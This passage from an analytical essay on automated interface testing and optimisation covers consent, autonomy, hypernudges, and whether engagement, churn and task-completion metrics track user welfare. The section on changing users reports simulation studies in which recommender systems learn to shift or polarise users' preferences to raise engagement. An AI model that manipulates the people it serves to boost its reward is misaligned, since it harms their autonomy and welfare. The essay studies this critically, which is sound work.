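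An optimiser also has no natural end date. When an ordinary test finishes, the company can tell people what happened and give everyone the better version. In *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, an essay for *Issues in Science and Technology*, Linnet Taylor argues that companies now treat software as permanently unfinished ("continual beta") and that their business depends on a population they can watch in real time. She also describes generative AI as an experiment on society as a whole. That uses "experiment" so broadly that almost any new product would count, but her point about constantly changing software is a good one.

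Automation can also reduce the harm an experiment does to its subjects. According to *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024), the original motivation for bandit algorithms was to design "ethical" medical trials that would produce useful data while limiting harm to patients. Moving people away from a treatment that seems to be failing is better than waiting for the trial to end. In a drug trial, however, the algorithm tries to raise something like the recovery rate. If an interface optimiser tries to raise minutes of use, moving people to the version that gets more use helps them only if more minutes are good for them.

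Nor does the burden of experimenting always fall evenly. To learn, a bandit sometimes has to show a person an option that currently looks worse, a cost to that person for the benefit of later users. Prompted partly by the concerns of Bird and colleagues, Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018), in *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation*, studied this cost mathematically. They used regret, the total shortfall from always giving each user the best option:

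R(T) = Σ (rₜ* − rₜ)

Here T is the number of users, rₜ* is the expected reward of the best option for user t, and rₜ is the expected reward of the option that user got.

In one example, inspired by driving directions, a standard contextual bandit serves a majority and a minority. When it serves the minority alone, the minority's regret stays below a fixed amount however many people arrive. When it serves both groups, the minority's regret grows at least in proportion to √T, so a hundred times as many users means roughly ten times the regret. Sharing the system with the majority therefore makes the minority worse off here, even though the algorithm has more data. In a slightly different example, sharing makes the minority better off, and provably no algorithm can achieve the better of the two outcomes in every case.

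Their other main result is that if users are varied enough, a "greedy" algorithm, which always picks the option that currently looks best, learns almost as well as any other, and the harm to the minority nearly disappears. The proofs assume idealised conditions and a reward that reflects what is good for the user. The result still suggests that a company should find out whether it needs to experiment deliberately before it decides which users will bear the harm.

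### Gig workers and public opinion

Most people never notice the tests they are in, but freelancers who find work through online platforms sometimes do, because the tests affect their income. Weiss (2024), in *The Disempowering Effects of Experimentation on Humans*, describes research by Rahman and colleagues (2023) on platforms that tested different ways of scoring freelancers' work, listing their skills and letting them communicate with clients. The changes affected freelancers' ratings and how much work they got.

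According to Weiss, platforms were open about such tests twenty years ago, and workers could opt in or out. Platforms now run them covertly, and people give up their rights when they create an account. Workers who noticed the constant changes came to see themselves as laboratory rats rather than valued users. They couldn't complain or opt out, because chatbots blocked their messages. They became frustrated and then apathetic, and their income and well-being declined.

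This evidence can't separate the effect of experimenting from the effect of bad changes and useless customer service. A platform that launched a harsher scoring system for everyone without testing it might have made people just as miserable. But the evidence exposes a weakness in the argument that a test gives people nothing the company couldn't have given them anyway. That argument holds for each change separately, but a worker who has to relearn the rules every few weeks suffers from the series of changes, and continuous testing produces more of them. Weiss compares it to finding, every time you walk into your office, that it has been rearranged and that your boss has changed how your work is judged.

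The wider public seems to care about being told about experiments. *Stop digital platforms treating people as lab rats*, Straub's reply to Weiss, summarised a 2024 survey on social media experiments by Straub and colleagues. Nearly 40% of users valued transparency most, more than chose any other factor, including the purpose of the research and the effect of the intervention. Many found it ethically troubling for experimenters to use bots or send private messages.

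More than 60% still put something else first. Bots and private messages also differ greatly from a new checkout page, so the survey is a better guide to what people think of experiments on their social lives than of routine design tests. It fits reasonably well with the finding that people judge a corporate experiment by its content, but suggests that secrecy bothers them too.

### Where would a duty to protect users come from?

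Random assignment is a poor basis for the duty to protect users. As defenders of testing point out, choosing by chance between two harmless pages harms nobody. And if the duty depended on randomising, a company could avoid it by switching to a greedy algorithm, which doesn't experiment deliberately, while its users went through much the same changes.

Deliberate exploration raises its own moral question, because it uses one person to learn something for the benefit of others. How much this matters depends on what the person loses. In the earlier sign-up example, a bandit that kept sending 5% of visitors to the weaker page lost about ten sign-ups out of 1,200, which matters more to the company than to the visitors. If the weaker option is a scoring system that leaves a freelancer without work for a month, the same procedure needs a much better justification.

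The aim of changing behaviour is too broad to create a duty to protect users. A designer who shortens a form wants more people to finish it, and most of those people want to finish it too. The purpose of a test does matter, but the current rules treat it strangely. In a passage that Mollen quotes, the legal scholar Calo observes that academics must follow the rules even when an experiment is meant to benefit the participants, while a company doesn't have to even when it profits at their expense.

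Risk is the most convincing basis for the duty. Mollen considers whether companies might deserve lighter rules because their experiments are safer, happen in different settings, have different goals, or involve people with different professional duties. On safety, Mollen cites harmful experiments that fell outside the research rules, including a test of a self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian. Settings and goals overlap, since universities also run studies in everyday life and companies also publish science. Mollen leaves the question of professional duties partly open.

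This shows that some company tests are as dangerous as some university studies, but not that companies should review every test in the same way. Mollen also concedes that there is little evidence that ethics rules prevent abuse, and that relaxing the rules for academics could remove the inconsistency. A more modest conclusion is that the level of protection should depend on the risk and not on who is paying. The Common Rule already has a threshold for this, counting a risk as minimal if the expected harm or discomfort is no greater than in daily life or a routine examination. Testing a new way of scoring freelancers may well exceed that threshold, though testing a new button colour clearly doesn't.

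With an optimiser, somebody has to make that judgement before the variants exist. Nobody can assess each page in advance, so it makes sense to assess what the software may change and for whom.

### Consent to thousands of tests

Defenders of testing point out that asking for consent to every test wouldn't work. Meyer reported that Bing users were in 15 tests a day. If each request took ten seconds, users would spend two and a half minutes a day answering them, and would soon click "yes" without reading.

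A single agreement at sign-up has the opposite problem, because it covers so much that it tells people almost nothing. *Gatekeeping Algorithms with Human Ethical Bias* (2018) points out that people often don't know they are in an experiment, or don't want to be, and asks whether the digital world needs new forms of informed consent. Informed consent is even harder to get when software writes its own variants. Unlike patients in a trial of two named drugs, users would be agreeing to variants that a language model hasn't written yet.

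People could still make a meaningful choice about which kinds of test to join. Someone might accept tests of page layout but refuse tests that affect their mood or pay, and the freelancers' old right to opt out shows that platforms can offer such a choice. That choice would matter most where the tests are few and the stakes are high. For the thousands of small tests, users have to rely on the company to keep harmful versions out, whatever they agreed to when they signed up.

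## The view that automated optimisation threatens autonomy

Critics who hold the third view think that automated optimisation threatens autonomy, a person's ability to decide and act for reasons they would endorse on reflection. This objection can apply even when a person has agreed to every test on an app and come to no measurable harm. Suppose someone opens a video app each night meaning to watch for ten minutes and ends up watching for an hour, because software has used months of testing to identify what keeps them there. They could object that the hour wasn't really their own decision.

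Most of these critics wrote before language models could build a working page, and many were writing about news feeds and adverts rather than buttons and menus. Some of their worries are about software that companies already use, while others are about what that software might do if companies gave it more data or longer-term goals.

### Influence that nobody notices

Someone hammering a nail looks at the nail, and notices the hammer only if it breaks. Susser (2019), in *Invisible Influence*, takes this example from the philosopher Martin Heidegger and applies it to software. Once people are used to an app, they stop looking at it and look through it, to the messages or the shoes they opened it for. His argument runs roughly like this:

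1. The way a choice is presented affects what people choose, because most everyday decisions are quick and rely on mental shortcuts.
2. Software now presents many of those choices, and can present them differently to each person.
3. People stop paying attention to software once they are used to it.
4. So a company can influence people's decisions without their noticing.
5. People can't endorse reasons they don't know about, so this influence undermines their autonomy.

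One of Susser's examples is the map Uber showed its drivers, which used colours to mark areas of high demand and gave the exact extra pay on offer there. In October 2015 Uber kept the colours but removed the exact figures. Drivers who had learned to follow the colours could go on following them without knowing what they would earn.

Step 3 is hard to dispute, but it also describes good design. Susser concedes that people want tools they don't have to think about, so invisibility can't be wrong in itself. Influence can't be wrong in itself either, because every interface influences its users. A page with two buttons has to put one first, and that one will probably get more clicks.

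This reply defeats the idea that companies should stop influencing people, but it doesn't justify any particular way of doing so. Most users would be content to learn that a company had shortened a form to help them finish it, whereas Uber's drivers might have been less happy to learn why the figures had been removed.

The philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar doubt that manipulation has to be hidden, since many biases work just as well on people who know about them. Autoplay, for example, can keep people watching another episode even when they resent it. Present-day software does influence people without their noticing, but that is a poor way to tell which software is unethical.

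### An interface that adapts to each person

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein define a nudge as a way of presenting options that predictably changes what people choose without forbidding any option or changing the costs much. Their best-known example is a cafeteria that puts the fruit in front of the cake. Susser asks what would happen if the cafeteria rearranged itself for every customer.

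Yeung (2016) had already named this kind of influence in *‘Hypernudge’*. She contrasts a speed hump, which slows every vehicle, including ambulances, with Google Maps, which suggests a route and, if the driver ignores it, works out another from the car's new position and the latest traffic. A hypernudge keeps adjusting in this way to what each person does and to trends across the population, and it also sends data back to the company for other uses. On a cancellation page, someone who ignores a discount might be warned on their next visit that they will lose their playlists. If the warning works, the system might make it the first message shown to people with similar histories.

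Google Maps is an awkward example for Yeung's case, because drivers choose their own destination and most are glad of a better route. Continuous adaptation makes software better at reaching whatever goal somebody gives it. The worry about autonomy is much stronger when the company chooses the goal, as with the Facebook features Yeung mentions that are designed to keep people logged in. She doubts that consent can solve the problem. Agreeing to share data isn't the same as agreeing to be deceived, and a sign explaining why the fruit is at the front might stop the arrangement from working.

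*An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* (Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman, 2018) describes a series of studies by Matz and colleagues with 3.5 million people. Adverts that matched a person's level of extraversion or openness to experience got up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than adverts that didn't. These increases are relative, though. If one in 1,000 people who see an unmatched advert buys the product, a 50% rise means one extra purchase for every 2,000 people who see a matched one.

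Parts of the hypernudge, such as contextual bandits, are now routine. Writing a new interface for each person is at a much earlier stage, at least in published research. Tailoring to personality is somewhere in between. Burr and colleagues wrote in 2018 that most companies still used cruder methods, and Benn and Lazar found little public information about how common such tailoring was.

### Moments of weakness

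Some mobile games monitor players' attention and change the game just before they lose interest and quit. Burr and colleagues think the likely purpose is to keep people playing until they reach the parts that cost money.

They also describe a 2012 experiment in which researchers trained a model to tell the BBC's most-clicked top stories from its less popular ones, using only titles and short descriptions. The researchers then used the model to score articles from 33 news outlets. By this measure, the BBC's own readers found the Daily Mirror, the Daily Mail and the Sun more appealing than the BBC. To explain why they still read the BBC, Burr and colleagues suggest that the model had learned what readers couldn't resist, which may differ from what they went looking for. Clicks alone can't distinguish this from a more innocent explanation, that people who come for serious news also enjoy the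 occasional lighter story without wanting a whole site of them.

An interface optimiser has the same problem. If a contextual bandit uses the time of day as an input and people accept a paid upgrade more often at 1am, it will offer the upgrade more often at 1am, even if it has no information about whether people are tired.

The same technique can also identify when someone needs help. Burr and colleagues mention a fitness tracker that reminds people to get ready for the bedtime they have committed to. The user has stated a goal and the software helps them meet it, which arguably increases their autonomy. The optimiser offering upgrades at 1am relies only on a record of what people did, without a goal the user has stated.

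### Why changing the user can pay

So far the user's tastes have stayed the same while the software has learned to exploit them. A more radical worry is that the software changes the tastes. Burr and colleagues start from a standard model of decision-making, in which an agent picks the action with the highest expected utility:

EU(a, s) = Σ P(s′ | a, s) × U(a, s′)

Here a is an action, such as recommending a video, and s is the current situation. Each s′ is a situation that might follow, P is its probability, and U is its value to the agent, for example 1 if the user clicks and 0 if not. The sum covers every possible s′. This case is special because the software's reward depends on what another decision-maker, the user, does next.

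Burr and colleagues distinguish several ways software can get a user to click. It can take away the alternatives (coercion), misdescribe what the user will get (deception), offer something that benefits both sides (trading) or exploit a bias (nudging). All of these aim at the user's next action, but long use of the software may also change the user's beliefs and values. Burr and colleagues call such changes second-order effects, and think they may often be unintended.

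An optimiser rewarded only for the next click gains nothing from changing a user, although it may do so by accident. An optimiser rewarded for future behaviour does stand to gain. Take a news app whose user likes long articles. The app can supply them, or it can push short clips, which the user finds less interesting at first but gradually gets into the habit of checking all day. Suppose the engagement scores are:

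| Strategy | Now | Later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfy existing tastes | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Cultivate a habit | 6 | 18 | 24 |

An optimiser that counts only the first period chooses the articles, since 10 is more than 6, but one that counts both periods equally chooses the clips. If the optimiser gives later engagement a weight of γ, the totals are 10 + 10γ for the articles and 6 + 18γ for the clips, which are equal when γ is 0.5. So forming the habit scores higher whenever later engagement counts for more than half as much as engagement now. The optimiser only has to learn that one sequence of actions scores higher than the other, which doesn't require a concept of a habit.

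Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, write the general version as

U = Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

where R is the reward at each step t and θₜ stands for the user's preferences, beliefs and emotions at that moment. The action at one step can change θ at the next, and the changed person then does the scoring. In the news app, the 18 comes from someone who already has the habit. If the person who first opened the app would have given that second period a 2, the habit is worth 8 by their standards and the articles are worth 20.

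The preferences people had before a system influenced them are not always the right ones to serve. People who learn to like opera are usually glad that somebody took them, even if they didn't want to go. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which version of a person's preferences should count, and find faults in all of them. A rule that serves people's initial preferences can keep them from changing for the better. A therapy chatbot that followed it might encourage the unhealthy thinking that a patient came in with. A more cautious rule allows influence only if every version of the person would prefer the result to having no system at all, but in some cases the only option it permits is doing nothing.

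Making the optimiser short-sighted doesn't solve the problem either. Clickbait raises clicks today but reduces trust later, so an optimiser that considers only the next step will keep choosing it, while one with a longer horizon has an incentive to stop. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motives for trying longer horizons. But they also show that, in a simplified model with two possible states of mind, changing the user is always optimal over a long enough horizon if the changed user is worth more per step in the long run.

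### Simulated users and real ones

Researchers have shown in simulations that software will act on this incentive. In an earlier paper, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained recommenders on simulated users whose tastes drifted in response to what they saw. Some of the recommenders used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward over many steps. The team scored each recommender on engagement and on how well its recommendations suited users' original tastes.

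| Recommender | Engagement | Score by initial tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The long-term recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one by steering users towards tastes that made their choices more predictable. Judged by users' earlier tastes, the things it gave them had a slightly negative value on average. The short-sighted recommender also shifted users' tastes, but less.

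Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, found that a recommender could learn to get more clicks by polarising simulated users. It made 30 suggestions to each user, choosing between left-wing, centrist and right-wing articles. With left-wing users, it first tested what they would click. It then recommended mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely opened but which made them more partisan. In the second half of the suggestions, it recommended left-wing articles, which they were now much more likely to click. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It mostly showed centrists, whom it couldn't polarise, what they already liked.

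Kasirzadeh and Evans call this "user tampering". By their definition, a recommender exploits user tampering if it makes a recommendation that it wouldn't have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on people's later preferences. Polarising users wasn't necessary, because a crude rule that recommended the first ten articles at random and then stuck with the best-scoring source earned a similar reward. Yet the software returned to the polarising strategy each time the researchers retrained it.

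Both teams built into their simulations the way of influencing users that their software found. Kasirzadeh and Evans programmed their simulated users to become more partisan when they saw opposing views, and call the simulation highly abstracted. Carroll and colleagues chose a set-up in which manipulation would be rewarded, and wrote that nobody had yet measured how much of it happens in practice. The simulations are good evidence that an optimiser will find a way to change people if an easy one exists, but they provide little evidence about whether real people are so easy to change.

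Real people also get bored, learn to ignore tricks and delete apps, all of which can spoil the plan. In the news example, suppose the habit forms with probability p, and the second period otherwise brings only 6 again. The expected total is then 12 + 12p, so cultivating the habit beats serving the articles only if p is greater than two-thirds. Beliefs may also be hard to change. Burr and colleagues cite research conducted with Facebook, which found that Facebook's feed only slightly reduced the opposing views people saw, and that people's own choice of friends mattered more. Burr and colleagues also found too little evidence to say whether heavy social media use can amount to an addiction.

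Adaptation isn't always a defence, though, because forming a habit is a way of adapting to an app. A company can also end up cultivating habits without software that plans ahead. If it uses a simple A/B test to compare two designs by how many people are still using the app after 30 days, it will tend to choose the one that builds a habit. This requires only methods already in use. Some large recommendation systems also use reinforcement learning, and Carroll and colleagues name YouTube and Meta among the companies leading the work. Software that plans a long campaign to change a particular person's tastes remains an extrapolation from simulations, although *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) points out that systems can learn manipulative behaviour without their designers intending it.

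### Power over large numbers of people

Benn and Lazar assess common complaints about automated influence, their term for using AI to collect and analyse people's data and then target them to shape their behaviour. They think critics focus too much on what a company does to each individual, and that the better objections concern what it does to society.

Their first example is privacy. They doubt that people have a right to sole control over innocuous records of what they clicked, since the company's site helped to produce those records. They also see nothing wrong with drawing conclusions from honestly obtained facts. Refusing to share data does little good, because a model trained on as few as a fifth of users can make predictions about the rest. But they object to the incentive for companies to try to record everything because any record of behaviour might earn money, since people who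 can never escape observation are less free.

They treat exploitation much the same way. Everyone's data together is very valuable and gives a few companies control over what society can learn from it, but one person's data is worth almost nothing, so exchanging it for a free service looks fair. Users might have demanded better terms if they could have bargained as a group.

Benn and Lazar accept that manipulation seriously wrongs some individuals, such as people whose feeds lead them into conspiracy theories. For most people, they argue, any one attempt at manipulation will probably fail, and little is at stake if it succeeds. They worry more about "stochastic manipulation", in which an influence too weak to matter much to any individual reliably moves a population. Suppose a streaming service has 50 million subscribers at £10 a month, and a redesigned cancellation page makes 1% of them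 stay one month longer than they wanted to. Each loses £10, which few will bother to complain about, and the company gains £5 million.

This is the best answer to the objection that personal effects are small, and it doesn't depend on any claim about remote control or remade personalities. Yeung also points out that a change to Facebook's feed can affect millions of people at once, whereas a speed hump affects one or two cars at a time. By the figures she cites, the average user had about 1,500 posts available each day and looked at 300, so the ranking largely determined which fifth they saw. Facebook typically changed that ranking two or three times a week.

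Supermarkets and newspapers also influence large numbers of people without being considered threats to self-government. Benn and Lazar argue that technology companies are different because they know how well their influence works, while everyone else has to guess. Continuous testing widens that gap, because companies learn a little more from each experiment about what influences people, and the people themselves usually learn nothing. The same secrecy weakens Benn and Lazar's claim that automated influence has surely played a significant part in recent political upheaval, since it's hard to see how outsiders can be sure of the effect if they can't measure it.

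The imbalance of knowledge and reach exists regardless of how companies use it. Benn and Lazar see no easy way to correct it, because asking platforms to steer people towards better choices would give those platforms more power, and handing control to governments could be worse. This dilemma is hardest to resolve for news feeds, where somebody has to decide what millions of people should read. A cancellation page is easier to deal with, since a regulator can forbid a company to hide the button without taking over the software that positions it.

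## Whether engagement, churn and task completion measure what is good for users

All three views of automated testing depend partly on what happens to users when a metric improves. The metrics are some evidence of what is good for users, since people mostly use things they like, but using an app more doesn't always make people better off. If it did, a company would have a good answer to many complaints about consent and autonomy. It is hard to tell when a better score means that users are happier.

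### Engagement and the user with two minds

A company that only wants to please its users can still make them worse off. It infers what people want from what they do (economists call this revealed preference), and people sometimes do things they would rather not. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host wonders whether to refill it, since the guest may have loved the crisps or may have been hoping that somebody would take the bowl away.

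Their model splits the user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen, while system 2 thinks ahead and has the preferences that the model treats as the user's real ones. The user looks at one post or video after another. If an item appeals to system 1, the user moves on to the next, whatever system 2 would prefer. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to stay. System 2 also decides whether to open the app.

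The result depends on four quantities:

- v̄ is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
- W is what the user could have gained by spending the same time on something else.
- q is the chance, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item appeals to system 1, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness".

While system 2 is interested, the user gains v̄ − W per item, and this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that, system 1 may keep the user scrolling for another p/(1 − p) items, each of which costs W and gives nothing back. The user's expected benefit S and session length T are therefore

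E[S] = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the first formula comes out negative, the user stays away and both are zero. Moreishness lengthens the session and lowers the benefit, because the same term appears with a plus sign in one formula and a minus sign in the other. With v̄ = 2 and W = 1, the numbers look like this:

| Content | p | q | Items per session | Benefit to user |
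|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.90 | 10 | 10 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.95 | 20 | 20 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.90 | 14 | 6 |
| Very moreish | 0.90 | 0.90 | 19 | 1 |
| Slightly more moreish still | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

A company that counted only items would see sessions roughly double whether it had made its content more interesting or just harder to put down, but the benefit to the user would be 20 in the first case and 1 in the second. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a company can change only its content's moreishness, or how hard it is to put down, the setting with the most engagement leaves the user with no benefit. Just beyond that setting, the user quits "cold turkey", and a company that had watched engagement climb for months would not know why.

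Some moreishness can be good for people, because content that appeals to impulse is often more enjoyable. Suppose an item's value rises linearly with p. The user's benefit then peaks at about 12 items per session, while engagement keeps rising to about 30 items, where the benefit is zero.

Engagement can also be a poor measure of what is good for users when nobody is acting on impulse. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, a summary of the work for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Raghavan (2022) gives the example of someone looking for a tutorial. If they watch a string of confusing videos instead of one clear video that solves the problem in a few minutes, engagement goes up but they are worse off.

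The model has implications for interface design as well as content. Autoplay may save people a click on a series of science videos, but on celebrity clips it may remove the only pause in which system 2 could have decided to stop watching. A test of autoplay on one kind of content is therefore weak evidence of its effect on another.

The proofs show that engagement and welfare can diverge, but not how often they do. They also assume that System 2 correctly predicts how a session will go, so nobody opens an app that will leave them worse off on average. Real people may lack this protection.

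### Paying people to scroll less

In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested whether people use social media more than they want to. They recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram adverts. Each participant installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They then randomly assigned two treatments.

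One intervention was a payment of $2.50 for every hour that people cut from their app use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments ended, the paid group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group for three weeks, and 12 minutes less for the next three weeks. Using the apps less had made it easier to keep using them less, a kind of habit that Kleinberg and colleagues leave out of their model.

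The other treatment let people set a daily time limit for each app, starting the next day, which they usually couldn't override on the spot. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 78% set ones that restricted their use and kept them through the final weeks. Use fell by 22 minutes a day (16%). On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks, which suggests they didn't want to spend as much time on the apps as they did.

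Allcott and colleagues fed these results into an economic model and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day, more than double the 22 minutes they measured directly. The rest comes from the model's prediction of how habits build up over time, which depends on assumptions such as a straight-line demand curve. Participants also underestimated their future use by about 4%, so the two-systems model, in which accurate foresight protects users, assumes slightly too much foresight.

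The effect of self-control problems varies widely around the average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, reports that they add less than ten minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% didn't want to change how much they used their phones. A single engagement figure combines all these people, and an optimiser that personalises the interface could raise it by concentrating on those who find it hardest to stop.

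Using the apps less made people feel slightly better. Those paid to cut back scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on an index of wellbeing, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Those given time limits scored 0.04 higher, a gain too small to rule out chance. The improvement came mainly from better concentration, and happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety did not change significantly.

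Studies that paid people to leave a platform found effects of a similar size. Deactivating Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections raised wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations. In two later experiments, people who left Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 election scored about 0.05 standard deviations higher than people who left for only one week. Participants know what they have given up, so some of the gain may come from expecting to feel better. On the other hand, someone who leaves while their friends stay may miss out on more than they would if everybody used the platform less.

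Social media can be valuable to users even if its average effects on wellbeing are small. Allcott and colleagues put the cost of overuse at about $4.62 per person over three weeks, or $20.3 billion a year for all American users. But they also cite estimates that a single platform gives its American users between $50 billion and more than $300 billion of value a year beyond what they pay. Both can be true if people benefit a lot from their first half-hour of use each day but are made worse off by the last.

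In judging an optimiser, the value of the time it adds matters more than the value of the time users already spent. The launches at Kuaishou raised time spent by 0.561% in total, and users could value the rest of their time on the app without welcoming the extra minutes. Those minutes might have come from better videos or from people staying up later than they intended.

The experiment has other limitations. It took place early in the Covid-19 pandemic, before short videos took over many feeds. Its participants were adult volunteers, though reweighting the sample to resemble the US population made the estimated self-control problem larger. The surveys also guided participants through setting their time limits, so a time-limit button buried in a menu would probably have less effect.

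### What people click and what they say they want

Researchers can also check an engagement metric by asking people directly. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, did this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets in Twitter's engagement-based ranking and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see others like them.

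People rated tweets in Twitter's ranked feed slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed (by 0.06 standard deviations), but rated the political ones lower (by 0.18). Tweets in the ranked feed also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards political opponents (by 0.24), and left readers feeling worse about those opponents. Twitter's own A/B tests had found that the ranking increased time spent on the site. Anyone choosing between the feeds by time spent would therefore have picked the ranked one, including the political tweets that people valued less.

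The ranking made readers feel slightly happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected it to make readers happier and less angry. They reasoned that platforms test for whether people come back, and that pleasant feelings bring them back.

Ranking by what people say they want also has problems. When the researchers rebuilt each feed from the tweets its reader valued most, anger and hostility fell, but mostly because tweets from the other political side disappeared. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. People may prefer such a feed even if it leaves them worse informed. But each rebuilt feed drew on only about 20 tweets, and a platform with millions to choose from might find civil tweets from the other side that readers would welcome. The study also covers a single moment, and longer experiments on Facebook and Instagram found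 that ranking had no significant effect on polarisation.

### Harm, habit and the word "addiction"

There is more dispute about whether engagement-driven design causes lasting harm than about whether people overuse products built this way. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, reviewed the subject in November 2026. Its review, *Addictive online design* (2026), links a business model that rewards engagement to common design features and the psychology behind them. It describes both problematic use and risks to wellbeing as "potential", and covers gaps in the evidence and points of debate. That caution is appropriate because the best experiments find small average effects. The centre's web page on the wider subject, *JRC Science for Digital Wellbeing*, lists dependency, harmful content and cyberbullying among the risks, but also counts skills and better communication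 as part of digital wellbeing.

Other accounts are more alarming. In *Addictive design on online platforms*, a European Parliament research service briefing, Negreiro and Anaç (2026) report that people are spending more and more time on online platforms, and say the European Commission's case against TikTok concerns a design that is especially harmful to minors and vulnerable adults. Rising use doesn't show harm by itself, since people would also spend longer on a service that had improved. Researchers quoted in The Irish Times' *Problematic internet use should be treated as a global health concern* (2026) regard problematic internet use as very common, increasing and seriously harmful. They count compulsive shopping, pornography and "cyberchondria" (anxiously looking up symptoms) as problematic use, so their warning covers much more than the design of feeds.

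Critics object to the word "addiction". ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank in Washington, says that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that the EU's own research acknowledges this. It adds that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use might cover books and television. ITIF is correct about the diagnosis, as the main American manual of mental disorders includes gambling disorder but not social media addiction. The World Health Organization, however, recognises a gaming disorder.

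An engagement metric can mislead even when no user is ill. Allcott and colleagues define addiction as a habit combined with a self-control problem, and both can be measured. The same test would work for books. If most readers paid to have their novels locked away at 11pm, publishers would have some reason to doubt that hours of reading measured enjoyment.

A company's good intentions don't establish that engagement is good for users either. TikTok told Euronews (2026) that the European Commission's findings about its addictive design were "categorically false". Schull, one of the experts in the same article, expects companies to deny trying to addict people and to say they design for engagement. On Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a company could say this honestly and still be giving users content that they keep consuming but, on reflection, would rather not.

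### Churn, and how easy it is to leave

Churn looks like a better guide than time spent to what is good for users, because people usually think more carefully about cancelling a subscription than about watching another clip. Raghavan suggests that how often people return to a platform may be a better measure of its value to them than how long they stay. In the two-systems model, deliberate thinking (system 2) governs the decision to return.

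Even so, churn is a crude measure. In the table above, the user keeps returning while her benefit falls from 10 to 1 and leaves only when it drops below zero, so a company tracking churn would miss the decline until then. Low churn can also be a bad sign in products that people hope to stop needing, such as dating sites, which lose two customers each time they make a lasting match.

The larger problem is that making it harder to leave also lowers churn. Suppose a subscription costs £10 a month and is worth £6 to someone who now rarely uses it. She loses £4 a month by staying. If cancelling takes an irritating half-hour that she would pay £8 to avoid, she puts it off and faces the same choice next month. After a year she has lost £48, and the company has counted her as a retained customer every month.

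In June 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Amazon over Prime, its paid membership for faster delivery and video, alleging that the company had enrolled people without their informed consent and then obstructed their attempts to cancel. Amazon's internal name for the cancellation process was "Iliad", after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War. The process involved four pages, six clicks and fifteen options, by the FTC's count. The agency also alleged that Amazon's managers had slowed or rejected simpler designs because they would have hurt the company's finances. Amazon denied breaking the law. It had simplified the process shortly before the lawsuit.

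In September 2025, a federal judge ruled that Amazon had broken the law by taking customers' billing details before disclosing Prime's terms. The cancellation process was still in dispute when the trial began, and Amazon settled within days without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds for an estimated 35 million customers, and to offer a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel.

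Business Insider reported in 2022, from internal documents, that Prime cancellations fell by 14% at one point after Amazon introduced Iliad. In an ordinary A/B test, that would count as a success. People designed Iliad, but an optimiser scored only on churn would also have kept it.

A company can test whether subscribers stay because they want to or because cancelling is hard by giving a random group a one-click cancel button and comparing their churn with everyone else's. If 4% normally leave each month and 6% leave with the button, some of the apparent loyalty was due to the difficulty of cancelling. Some of the extra 2% may have clicked in haste, so the company should also count how many come back.

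### Whose task is complete?

Task completion is the metric most likely to match what a user wants. Someone who opens a railway website to buy a ticket wants to finish buying it, so a page that helps more people do that in less time is probably better for both the passenger and the company.

The company decides what counts as a completed task. It might be signing up for a free trial that becomes a paid subscription, agreeing to share data, or adding insurance to a ticket. Some visitors came to do those things, while others only wanted to see the price. If 200 people open a checkout page, 150 to buy and 50 to check the delivery charge, a page that let everyone do what they came for would have a completion rate of 75%. Any rise above that would mean selling to people who hadn't come to buy. Some of them may be pleased with the purchase, but the completion rate can't show which.

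Customers opened Amazon's Iliad process to cancel. If Amazon had defined cancelling as the task, it would have counted each attempt abandoned halfway as a failure.

Sengupta and colleagues' agents redesigned a web form, and the new version brought in 4.4 times as many sign-ups. The increase doesn't show whether the old form had been confusing people who wanted to join, which would make the result excellent, or the new form had made it less clear what they were joining, which would make it worrying.

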